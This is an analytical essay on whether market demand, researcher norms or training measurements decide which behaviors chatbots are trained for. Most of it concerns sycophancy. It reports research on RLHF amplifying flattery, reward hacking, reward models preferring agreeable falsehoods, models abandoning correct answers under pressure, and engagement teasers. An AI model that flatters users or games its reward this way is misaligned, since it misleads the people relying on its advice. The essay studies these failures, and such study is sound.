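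The calculation doesn't fully support Shear's word "inevitable." Chance differences between candidates are large compared with the effect of selection, so about one in five labs that followed the first process would have a less flattering model after five releases than when they began. If the candidates were much alike to begin with, a rise of 1.7 standard deviations could also be too small to notice. The result also depends on the correlation between retention and flattery, which may be higher for a companion app than for a coding tool. If the correlation were zero, selection for retention would have no effect on flattery, and if it were negative, selection would reduce flattery.

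### Whether buyers would leave a flatterer

The main objection to the demand view is that most people who ask for advice also want it to be right. If customers leave a chatbot that misleads them, chatbots that flatter more could retain fewer customers, and market demand would favor frankness.

The reaction to the GPT-4o update gives the objection some support. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality*, quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who compared the update to New Coke, the 1985 recipe that won taste tests and failed in shops. She wrote that "more flattering answers probably win a side-by-side," but that users hate flattery when it is everywhere. If she is right, a short test and a long one would favor different models, and a company that cared about next year's subscriptions would want the long one. *User Detection and Response Patterns*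 describes some users who, once they felt manipulated, limited the chatbot to practical tasks or stopped using it for emotional matters. Businesses have even more reason to object. VentureBeat warned that a flattering chatbot could approve risky code or steer employees toward poor technical choices.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model's language was measurably sycophantic, yet people who used it made more accurate choices on average where there was a right answer. The researchers found "little evidence that market forces or user selection" made the sycophancy more distorting. These results are a serious problem for the claim that demand will steadily make advice worse, but less of a problem for the claim that demand favors a flattering tone, since a model can praise a user and still supply useful information. The researchers didn't rule out harm in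 other settings, such as politics.

Defenders of the demand view reply that users find accuracy much harder to judge than warmth. A programmer finds out within minutes that code doesn't run, but someone whose business plan wins praise may learn only a year later that the sales forecast had no basis, and may then blame the economy. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants called the flattering model "objective" and "fair" about as often as the other model. Users like these can't punish a chatbot for flattery because they don't know they are receiving it.

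Partial checking by users may even make an AI more sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company that wants its AI to look reliable to users who can't tell how reliable it is. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best by moving some answers toward what users already believe, even though it gains nothing from agreement itself. If users check all answers at the same rate, the company does best by exaggerating how far its answers depart from those beliefs.

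The reply seems strong for personal advice but weak for code. It also explains how a backlash like the one in April 2025 could fail to end flattery, since users complained about praise too crude to miss. Some had already found a way around the milder kind. Goedecke's *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"* had advised people to tell the chatbot that someone else had written their work. A user who does this clearly wants accuracy, but a company that looks only at retention would count the visit as a success.

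### Predictions

If market demand sets the targets, those targets should change when a lab's customers change. A lab that starts selling to businesses should train its business product to be franker while keeping its consumer chatbot agreeable, even if its staff and methods stay the same. Flattery should be most common where users can't check the answer, and after a public backlash it should return in a form that is harder to notice. Written rules against flattery should hold until the company starts losing users because of them.

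If managers ordered a behavior, there should be traces in instructions, budgets or staff's objections, and the behavior should change soon after the managers change their minds. Selection among candidates would leave no such record, and should produce flattery gradually, along with other habits that keep users around, such as needless follow-up questions. This drift should be faster at labs that test many candidates over short periods, and an accurate sycophancy test should stop it even if the company's customers and revenue targets stay the same.

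If market demand sets the targets, labs with similar customers should train models that behave similarly. Rozado's informal experiment gives mixed evidence for this view. He simulated 2,400 conversations in which a user challenged a model's first answer, and had another model judge whether the reply contained flattery. Newer models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 tended to flatter more than older ones, as the demand view would predict for a period of growing competition. But the rate ranged from around 10% of replies in some models to more than 50% in others. Differences between their customers might explain part of that range, but because these are general-purpose chatbots, the choices of the people who train them could explain much of it.

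## The case that researchers and developers set the targets

General-purpose chatbots compete for much the same customers, yet some flatter users several times as often as others. People who credit researcher push look for the explanation inside the labs. In their view, researchers settled the assistant's basic character before it had a mass market. In 2021, a polite assistant that answered questions, admitted what it didn't know and refused to help build a bomb was a research design. ChatGPT brought that design to the public in late 2022, initially as a research preview.

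People who hold this view can accept that customers have a good deal of influence. Customer ratings may make an assistant warmer or chattier, but developers decide its purpose and how much ratings can change it. Developers also write some rules that no user can turn off. For example, OpenAI's rules forbid its models from entering a relationship that weakens a user's desire for human company, even if the user wants that.

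### A character designed in the lab

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., December 2021) called an AI aligned if it was "helpful, honest, and harmless". The researchers worked at Anthropic, which did not yet sell a chatbot. They chose these criteria because the three words were "simple and memorable" and seemed to cover most of what the researchers themselves wanted. A helpful AI attempts the task, asks for missing details and redirects an ill-informed request. An honest one is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence, and doesn't pretend to abilities it lacks. A harmless one refuses dangerous requests and takes care with advice that could have serious consequences. By this standard, praising a business plan that has a baseless sales forecast is dishonest, and arguably unhelpful too.

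Getting a model to behave roughly this way took little effort. Two of the researchers wrote 14 imaginary conversations, about 4,600 words in all, without much planning, and placed them before each user's request. The model imitated the assistant in them and often avoided harmful behavior too, though none of the conversations showed a refusal. Askell and colleagues then trained a model to respond as if the conversations came before every request. Two people's idea of good conversation had become a behavioral target without any customer's involvement. Anthropic kept the same definition when it began using RLHF in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022).

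Months after Anthropic researchers proposed "helpful, honest and harmless" as a standard for AI assistants, OpenAI's alignment team adopted it for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The team trained InstructGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which researchers had first developed for simulated robots and Atari games. Demand for chatbots can't explain the invention of RLHF, so it can help test whether researchers' discoveries determine which behaviors get trained.

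### Whose preferences InstructGPT learned

OpenAI already had customers for GPT-3, which makes InstructGPT a better case for comparing market demand with researcher push. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers, chosen partly for how well they recognized sensitive prompts and how often they agreed with the researchers on a trial task. The researchers wrote the raters' instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. They acknowledged that they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", along with those of the raters and customers.

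InstructGPT sometimes hedged when the answer was fairly clear, a behavior customers are unlikely to have requested. The researchers suspected that it came from their own instruction to raters to reward humility about what one can know. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, for example, the model wrote about unpredictable factors, although the pumpkin would probably explode.

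During training, the researchers put helpfulness to the user ahead of preventing harm, because doing otherwise would have required difficult design decisions that they left for later. In the final evaluation, they asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The reward therefore favored customers' requests over the researchers' own stated priorities.

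Customers influenced InstructGPT through the prompts they typed, but researchers defined what counted as a good answer. All 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning stage came from people trying out OpenAI's models on its website. In a related set of prompts, about 57% asked for open-ended writing or ideas, while about 18% asked the model to classify something or answer a question, the tasks that public research datasets emphasized. OpenAI trained other versions of GPT-3 on two of those datasets, and raters preferred InstructGPT to those versions 78% and 79% of the time. The customers weren't yet a mass market. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted users from a waitlist, and the first people on it were its own employees.

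A separate group of raters, whom the researchers had not screened and who produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original group did. This also counts somewhat against researcher push, because InstructGPT's designers may have found a character that most people would like rather than imposed their own taste.

The early history also can't explain why the character has lasted. The helpful assistant may have lasted because customers paid for it, whoever designed it. Honesty and harmlessness are more useful for distinguishing researcher push from market demand, because a company can lose users by training for them.

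### Science, safety and the founder's vision

Researcher push can come from scientific interest, safety norms or a founder's idea of the product, and these don't always favor the same behavior.

Scientifically motivated researchers want to solve problems that their peers respect, and they often measure success with a *benchmark*, a standard set of test questions. This encourages work on whatever is easy to score, such as mathematics and coding. The motive explains less about why models are trained to be warm or flattering. High scores also have commercial value, so a lab that trains for them may not be following its researchers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 had beaten OpenAI's models on independent benchmarks.

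Safety norms are convictions about what a model shouldn't do, even if a customer asks. They conflict with demand more often than scientific interest does, so they are a better test of whether researchers or the market decides what gets trained. However, a norm that only protects the company from lawsuits may reflect the influence of lawyers more than that of researchers.

Founders and executives can also set targets by deciding what kind of thing they want to build. Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft* reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wants "humanist" systems that are controllable, subordinate to people and designed to serve them. An executive with authority over the people who train the models can pursue such a vision without a research finding or customer survey to support it. Businesses may well prefer controllable AI too,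 so Suleyman's vision doesn't necessarily go against demand.

### Written rules on flattery, engagement and dependence

All three companies have put norms into writing. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) compares the model to a conscientious employee who shouldn't say yes to everything "like a sycophant". The model may politely object when a request goes against the user's interests, but it should respect the user's final decision. It must not pursue revenue for OpenAI. In one example, a user on the free plan who needs quick coding hints and has little money wonders about upgrading. The model should say that the free plan may be enough.

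OpenAI ranks its rules. Those at the two highest levels, root and system, bind the model whatever users or business customers ask. The rest are defaults that business customers, and usually users, can change. The ban on pursuing revenue and the rule on relationships that displace human contact are root rules, but the rule against sycophancy is a default. A user can therefore ask for flattery more freely than for a relationship that cuts them off from other people. OpenAI appears to treat flattery as partly a matter of taste and dependence as a harm.

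Anthropic published its current constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in January 2026. Amanda Askell, who was also the first author of the 2021 proposal, and Joe Carlsmith are its lead authors, and the credits include several Claude models. An earlier Anthropic text, known as the "soul document", illustrates the company's approach to flattery. It advises being "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic" (quoted in a set of research notes, wphillipmoore, 2026) and treats deliberately vague answers that placate people as a breach of honesty. It also says Claude should avoid sycophancy and should not encourage excessive engagement or reliance "if this isn't in the person's genuine interest".

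That last condition appeals to a *considered preference*, meaning what a user would want on reflection and with knowledge of the effects. One person might rely on Claude every day to manage an illness and endorse this on reflection, while another might chat with it every night and wish they didn't. Both would look like loyal customers in usage data. A developer who trains the model to treat them differently is overriding current demand, though perhaps in favor of what the second person would pay for later.

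THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) that Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revision to guide development from 2027. For now, the code shows what Microsoft's executives intend but can't explain how any of its existing models behave.

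Researchers may have written these norms, rather than companies writing them for the market. Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions*, a 2024 commentary on the first Model Spec, guesses that OpenAI's training team had such a document before the product team asked for a modern one. OpenAI said at the time that the Model Spec drew on documentation it already used and on its research into model behavior, which fits the guess.

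Other passages suggest commercial influence. One of the Model Spec's three goals is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. OpenAI also gives business customers broad freedom to restrict what a model does, reasoning that those who restrict users too much "will be less competitive in an open market". Legal and communications staff comment on drafts, and OpenAI revises the text in response to public feedback. The Model Spec seems to be a company document that researchers have a large share in shaping.

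### Whether the models follow the rules

A written norm becomes a behavioral target only if training rewards it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* points out that the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, broke a rule already in the Model Spec.

Published tests give a rough measure of how closely the models follow the rules. Guo and Wolfe used OpenAI's models to help write 596 prompts covering 225 parts of the Model Spec. They had GPT-5 Thinking score each answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and counted a median score of 6 or 7 as compliance. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Instant on 82% and GPT-5 Thinking on 89%. Two later models, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, complied on 84% and 87%.

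With 596 prompts, random variation would move a score by about three percentage points either way. The gain since GPT-4o is too large to be chance, but the order of the later models is less certain. The prompts are mostly simple, everyday requests, with fewer than three for each part of the Model Spec, so they provide little evidence about any single rule, such as the one on flattery. The model that did the grading also got the highest score, and it may have favored answers like its own.

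Even a perfect compliance score wouldn't prove that the rules shaped the model. Guo and Wolfe tested older models against rules that OpenAI had changed since training them, which probably lowered the models' scores. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behavior up to three months ahead, and when a model departs from it, the company may change either the model or the spec. If it rewrites a rule to match what the model already does, compliance rises even though the rule didn't change the model's behavior. A good test would finalize the text before training the model, then compare that model with one trained without the text.

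In Anthropic's study of how people ask Claude for guidance, an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). The written norm against sycophancy therefore appears to hold most of the time, though the study can't show how often Claude would have flattered users without it. The norm holds least well in areas where users can rarely check the answer, as the demand view would predict. But raters and researchers may also disagree about what frankness requires on spirituality, so the figures fit either view.

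OpenAI's release notes record a smaller failure. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce teasers such as "You'll never believe…", about six months after adding the rule against pursuing goals such as revenue. These teasers seem designed to keep people chatting, although the notes don't explain how the model learned them. The developers' decision to reduce them is some evidence of their influence, but it came only after release, and users may have complained first.

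Outsiders can rarely check more than this. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, notes that it is often unclear whether a written rule has a matching test. It can also be hard to tell whether an incident is a single error or part of a wider pattern.

### Researchers as their own customers

People in the labs also use the models they build. In an October 2026 securities filing reported by Infobae, Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Its engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it. The people who decide how Claude should respond to a flawed program therefore work with colleagues who receive its responses all day. If Claude approves buggy code to please an engineer, that engineer may have to find the bug later.

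This makes it difficult to separate demand from push. Myers and Marquis counted a factory's wish to improve its own production as market demand, and would presumably have counted Anthropic's own use of Claude in the same way. The staff don't pay for Claude, but Anthropic can't sell the computing power they use. Unlike ordinary buyers, though, the staff can change the product themselves, and they don't need sales figures or an A/B test to learn that it annoys them.

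Developers' own use of coding models probably makes those models franker and more careful, but internal use should have less effect on companion behavior. Some developers Miller interviewed wouldn't use AI for emotional support themselves, so they would have little experience of their own to draw on and depend on data from strangers to tell whether a chatbot has become too flattering or possessive.

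Even for coding, the effect of internal use is hard to isolate, because businesses also buy coding models and want many of the same things. The clearest evidence would be training for a behavior that researchers need but few customers would pay for. OpenAI's planned "automated researcher" may provide such evidence, because its first users will probably work at OpenAI, though the company could sell it later.

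### Who controls the computing power

Researchers can't train a large model without processors, data and permission, all of which managers control. In a February 2026 Financial Times report, reprinted by the Irish Times as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, ten current and former employees described how OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers had to apply to top executives for computing "credits". Several people close to the company said that researchers who didn't work on language models often got none, or too few to find out whether an idea worked. Without credits, researchers can't produce the results that would help them argue for credits.

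Three departures show different sides of the dispute:

- Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, wanted to work on models that keep learning after training. Leaders rejected his appeals for more computing power and staff, and he left in January 2026 after seven years.
- Andrea Vallone led research on model policy. Two people familiar with her exit said that she had an "impossible" mission, to protect the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. She joined Anthropic in January 2026.
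- Tom Cunningham, an economist, left in 2025 and suggested that the company was moving from impartial research toward work that promoted it.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the report's account. He said that long-term, foundational research still received most of the company's computing power and investment, with hundreds of bottom-up projects. Both accounts could be true, since a company can devote most of its computing power to research and still refuse nearly everything that doesn't involve language models.

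Tworek's case is also less of a conflict between science and sales than it first appears, because another researcher overruled him, perhaps with ChatGPT in mind. His main opponent was Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who reportedly thought the company's existing approach was more promising. The dispute was about how models learn, not how they behave toward people.

Vallone's case is more directly about behavior, but the evidence is limited. "Impossible" could mean that executives wouldn't accept a loss of engagement, or that nobody knew how to protect attached users without hurting them. She did not comment. It would help to know what she proposed and who refused it.

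Altman's "code red" memo is better evidence that managers can set priorities. According to The American Bazaar, it called for improvements in ChatGPT's speed, personalization and reliability, and postponed work on advertising, shopping agents and a personal assistant. It doesn't show that Altman told staff to train ChatGPT to flatter users. He was reacting to a competitor, which supports the demand view, but he also delayed some likely sources of revenue to improve the chatbot.

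Control over computing power may matter less for changing a chatbot's manners than for building a new kind of model. Ouyang and colleagues used 60 petaflop/s-days, a measure of total calculation, to train their largest InstructGPT model with reinforcement learning. Training GPT-3 had taken 3,640, about 60 times as much. A small team could therefore change a model's behavior with relatively little computing. Labs now do far more reinforcement learning, so the gap has probably narrowed. Managers also decide whether to release a model, so a frank model can't affect users without their approval. In April 2025, they released the GPT-4o update despite some testers' doubts.

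Defenders of researcher push reply that managers need researchers. Few people can do this work, so a company that ignores its researchers' norms may have to pay more to keep them, as the study of biologists' job offers suggests, or may lose them to a rival. Vallone's move to Anthropic supports the claim that researchers may leave, but nothing suggests that OpenAI changed its plans to keep her. Even Tworek, who was senior and had led OpenAI's work on reasoning, couldn't get what he asked for.

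Departures can also weaken researchers' influence at the labs that most need it. When people who object to flattery leave a lab, fewer remain to oppose it, and the rival that hires them may already share their view. Researchers might then have a large effect on the industry but hardly any on the lab under the strongest commercial pressure. Askell's career shows that researchers can bring norms from one lab to another. She worked on InstructGPT at OpenAI and later helped write both the 2021 proposal and the 2026 constitution at Anthropic.

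### What researcher push should look like

If researchers and developers set the targets, models' behavior should change when a lab's staff, methods or beliefs change, even if its customers don't. Labs that sell to similar people should keep training noticeably different models for years. We would also expect a lab to keep a rule even when it drives users away.

The three sources of researcher push would produce different patterns in model behavior. If scientific interest drives training, models should improve at whatever researchers can score, including abilities few customners notice. If a safety norm does, the same standard should apply to free users, subscribers and businesses, since the harm doesn't depend on who pays. It would count against this explanation if a lab trained the model it sells to businesses to be frank but let its consumer chatbot flatter users. Behavior that follows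 a founder's vision should be stable while the founder is in charge and could change abruptly under a successor.

Labs that use their own models heavily should also fix coding faults sooner than faults in emotional conversations, even where the two uses bring in similar revenue.

Vallone's move to Anthropic in January 2026 offers a small test of whether researchers bring their norms to a new employer. If they do, Claude's treatment of emotionally attached users should have changed in the following months in ways that match her earlier work, without a matching change in who uses Claude. Such a change would be weak evidence on its own, because Anthropic may have hired her to carry out a plan it already had.

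## The case that training methods and measurements decide

People who hold a third view think that nobody wanted many of the behaviors that models end up with, whereas the demand and researcher views both assume that somebody did. Developers can't train a model directly for good advice, so they train it for something they can measure, such as a rater's choice or another model's score, and the model learns whatever raises that measurement. Training on heart emojis, for example, apparently taught Meta's chat model to say goodbye too early, which neither users nor researchers wanted.

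In *reward hacking*, a model earns a high score without doing what its developers meant the score to measure. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats sycophancy as one of the main forms of reward hacking.

### Early evidence on sycophancy

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues tested Anthropic's models with simulated users who described their views on politics, philosophy or language research and then asked for the model's opinion. Larger models, up to 52 billion parameters, agreed with the user more often. Later papers describe RLHF's effect differently. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, write that the large models already agreed with users before RLHF, and that RLHF neither increased nor reduced this tendency. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy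 in large language models*, write that RLHF sometimes increased it.

Wei and colleagues ran the same tests on Google's PaLM models. Sycophancy rose by 19.8% between the 8-billion and 62-billion-parameter versions, and by another 10% at 540 billion. The researchers saw no obvious reason why size should have this effect. Instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, made the smallest model repeat the user's opinion 26% more often. The researchers suspected that this tuning had failed to teach the models to distinguish a user's opinions from instructions, so the models followed both.

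The models even agreed with users about absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When the user gave no opinion, all but the smallest instruction-tuned model rejected such claims nearly every time, but they tended to accept them when the user did. Brief extra training on examples in which a claim's truth was unrelated to the user's opinion largely eliminated this behavior in the larger models.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* examined human judgments as a possible cause of sycophancy. The researchers used GPT-4 to label 23 qualities in 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data, then estimated how each quality affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of those choices, but no single quality changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favored truthful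 responses.

The researchers then wrote replies to users who believed one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model for Claude 2 scored a persuasive, agreeable falsehood above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the falsehood, but on the hardest misconceptions the falsehood scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also tended to prefer corrections that explained the mistake, though less reliably on harder topics.

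These figures are close to a worst case, because the researchers had picked each falsehood from 4,096 attempts for its high score. The raters also didn't hold the misconceptions and couldn't look anything up. A rater who picks a well-written falsehood under those conditions has probably made a mistake, not expressed a wish for flattery, but training treats both the same way.

### How training amplifies a slight preference

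Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how a small bias among raters can become a strong habit in a model. In RLHF, developers usually reward a model for high scores and penalize it for drifting away from the version they started with. Let β be the strength of that penalty, p0(y|x) the probability that the starting model gives response y to prompt x, and r(x,y) the reward for that response. If training works perfectly, the new probability is

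p(y|x) ∝ p0(y|x) · exp(r(x,y) / β)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the last step is to divide by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives a derivation. A small β means a weak penalty, so differences in reward count for more.

Suppose a model praises a weak business plan half the time and criticizes it the other half, and praise scores 0.2 higher. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of praise by exp(0.2 / 0.1), or about 7.4. After training, the model praises the plan 88% of the time.

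In the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of 0.2 means that people prefer praise in about 55% of comparisons. They prefer criticism in the other 45%, but the trained model offers it only 12% of the time. Neither the raters nor the developers asked for a model that praises this often.

| Share of praise before training | Reward advantage of praise | β | Share after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.2 | 1 | 55% |
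| 50% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 88% |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.05 | 98% |
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 7% |
| 50% | −0.2 | 0.1 | 12% |

When training is weak, the rise in flattery is approximately

rise ≈ Cov(a, r) / β

Here a is 1 for a flattering response and 0 for any other, and the covariance measures how much flattery and reward vary together among the starting model's responses. (Shapira and colleagues define β as the reciprocal of the β used here, so they multiply by it.) With only two possible responses, the covariance is the product of their probabilities and the reward gap, or 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05. At a β of 1, the formula gives a rise of five percentage points, which matches the table. At 0.1 it gives 50 points, well above the true 38, so it is only a rough guide when training is strong.

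Strong training can also reverse the direction of the change. Suppose criticism always scores 0.5, while nine in ten flattering replies score 0.4 and the tenth scores 1.0. Flattery then has the lower average, 0.46, and at a β of 1 its share falls slightly below 50%. With stronger training, at a β of 0.1, its share rises to 94% because the model has learned to produce the rare flattering replies that score 1.0. A developer who checked only average scores would have expected flattery to decrease.

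To see how common such biases are, Shapira and colleagues took questions on which a user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the best-scoring response from larger sets made answers more sycophantic on those prompts and more truthful on the rest. RLHF can therefore reduce or increase sycophancy, depending on which responses receive higher rewards.

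A developer could cancel the effect by penalizing responses that agree with a false claim (a penalty of 0.2 would be enough in the business plan example), but would need a reliable way to detect those responses. Shapira and colleagues also suspect, but haven't tested, that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, as with the thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI used for GPT-4o.

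### When the scores and the raters disagree

Reward models don't always copy people's preferences faithfully, so the resulting behavior can't always be described as demand that training exaggerated. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote responses to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, heavier in jargon or more like a list, then asked both people and models to choose between the versions. Across the five traits, the models disagreed with the human majority about 39% of the time. People slightly disliked the traits on average, while a strong reward model clearly favored them.

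Flattery was partly an exception, since reward models favored it about as often as people did. But general-purpose models acting as judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A lab that switched from human raters to such judges to save money could end up with a more flattering model, even if its customers and researchers wanted the same things as before.

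The way a company collects ratings also affects which behaviors get trained. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared three sets of human preferences. In all three, raters chose the more agreeable response more often, but the margin ranged from 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points and was often largest where the user was right. For false claims about morals or relationships, the margin was 23.4 points among visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models, and −2.3 points in a project that recruited raters from five countries to study their differing values. Training on the Chatbot Arena ratings would therefore reward agreement with these claims, while training on the five-country ratings would slightly discourage it.

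Training for well-intended values can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI judge either emphasize or suppress values such as supportiveness and empathy, then trained a small Llama model on the judge's scores. Emphasizing the values led to about three percentage points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them. The effect is modest, and the researchers had selected 20 values that seemed likely to produce it. Among randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

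### Sycophancy without a preference for it

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, dispute the usual focus on ratings as the source of sycophancy. They tested three open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, at each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. OLMo 3's largest rise in agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came after preference training, in a stage that rewards checkable answers. Tülu 3 gained only 1.5 points in its equivalent stage, so the large rise may be peculiar to OLMo 3.

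Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data may be more to blame than human preferences. But much of that data came from commercial models that had already gone through preference training, so human ratings may have influenced it indirectly.

Part of the disagreement comes from using one word for two behaviors. Yao and colleagues found that pretrained models already lean toward an answer that someone suggests in the prompt, and give more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. But these models mostly kept a correct answer when the user only replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." After further training, every model they could compare gave up correct answers more often than its pretrained version. In Tülu 3 the problem was worst after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training reduced it, whereas in OLMo 2 it grew at every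 stage.

The strongest evidence that training can instill a behavior by accident comes from *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026). The paper measured how often OLMo 3 abandoned a correct answer under pressure, and found that preference training had raised the rate from 12% to 32%. For half the preference data, OLMo 3's developers had simply treated a large model's response as better than a small model's, and the large model happened to be 22.5 times as likely to give in to users.

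Only 11 of about 260,000 examples in the data had a user correcting the model on a fact, and none of those showed it wrongly backing down. Filtering out suspicious examples barely helped, which suggests that faint signs of the habit were spread across the whole set. When Blank and colleagues trained only on the pairs of large-model and small-model responses, the rate reached 35%. When they swapped the labels so that the small model's responses counted as better, it fell to 0.6%.

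Yang and colleagues found a much smaller effect of preference training on the same model, but they tested it on mathematical and medical questions with a series of escalating objections. OLMo 3 already gave in about 60% of the time on that test before preference training. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but the label swap is good evidence that it was accidental. The developers chose the large model's responses for their quality, and training on them also passed on its tendency to give in.

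### The goblins in ChatGPT

Commercial models pick up accidental traits too. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The company later traced the habit to "Nerdy", one of several personalities users could select. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its uses of the word.

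The instructions for Nerdy asked for playful language, and a reward signal encouraged the model to follow them. OpenAI compared responses to the same training tasks and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, this signal tended to score responses higher when they mentioned goblins or gremlins. Creature metaphors had become a target of training, though OpenAI says it rewarded them "unknowingly".

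The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy personality, where the reward did not apply. OpenAI thinks this was partly due to a feedback loop in which some of the model's writing about goblins became training examples, which made it mention goblins more often. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but its training started before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more than its predecessor.

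Demand and researcher push each explain part of this, since personalities are a product feature and OpenAI's staff decided what a nerdy one should sound like, but neither explains the goblins. Flattery is harder to call an accident, because it may also bring users back.

### Why mathematics and code attract training

Measurements may also influence which abilities developers work on. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that a task is easier to train for when its answers are easier to check. Ideally, everyone agrees on what a good answer is, checking takes seconds, a computer can check many answers at once, and the check is rarely wrong and can rank answers as well as pass or fail them. A mathematics problem with an answer key meets most of these conditions, but a business plan meets hardly any, because investors disagree about it and its results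 may take years and depend partly on luck.

Reinforcement learning needs scores for a huge number of attempts. A team working on mathematics can get these scores cheaply and soon learn whether a new method helps, while a team working on business advice has to pay raters or trust a reward model. Developers could therefore put more effort into mathematics even if customers cared more about advice.

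Wei's essay gives examples but no data on how labs divide their effort. Code is a poor test of the argument, because businesses pay for it and engineers at the labs use it themselves. Mathematics is a better test, although researchers value it for its own sake and a lab may hope that skill at mathematics carries over to work that sells. Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key or a set of tests. Labs have more reason to pay for that preparation where they expect revenue, so past customer demand may be part of why code is so easy to check today.

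### Someone chose the measure

Critics of this view reply that people choose the measurements. OpenAI's staff designed the Nerdy reward, and OLMo 3's developers decided to treat a large model's answers as better. Such choices may reflect a sales target, a deadline or a researcher's taste, in which case demand or researcher push still explains the result.

Defenders answer that choosing a measure is different from choosing its side effects. OpenAI chose to reward playfulness, and ChatGPT developed a habit of mentioning goblins. The same reward signal would have produced that habit even if OpenAI's staff had wanted something else. If they had scored playfulness another way, ChatGPT might have developed a different habit or none.

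The answer is convincing for effects that nobody foresaw, but less so once developers know about them. Researchers had documented sycophancy by 2022 and linked it to human ratings by 2023. A company that trained on users' ratings in 2025 without testing for sycophancy may not have wanted a sycophantic model, but it accepted a known risk.

After the discovery, OpenAI removed the reward that favored goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. If a company instead finds the cause of a habit but leaves the habit in place because users keep coming back, market demand is sustaining it, even though a measurement created it. The measurement view therefore explains where behaviors come from better than it explains which ones last.

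### What to expect if measurements decide

A model's behavior should change when a lab changes its raters, its AI judges or the source of its training examples, even if its customers and its staff's goals stay the same. The label swap by Blank and colleagues tested this on a small scale. A lab that replaces human raters with AI judges should get more flattery and vagueness unless it corrects for the judges' biases.

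Models from labs that share data, or train on one another's outputs, should share odd habits even if the labs sell to different customers. Some of those habits should be useless to everyone, as the goblins were. Models that developers give away should be sycophantic too, which fits the results for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3.

Side effects should usually grow as training optimizes harder for the same score, and sometimes appear only under strong training. Small trials would then miss them.

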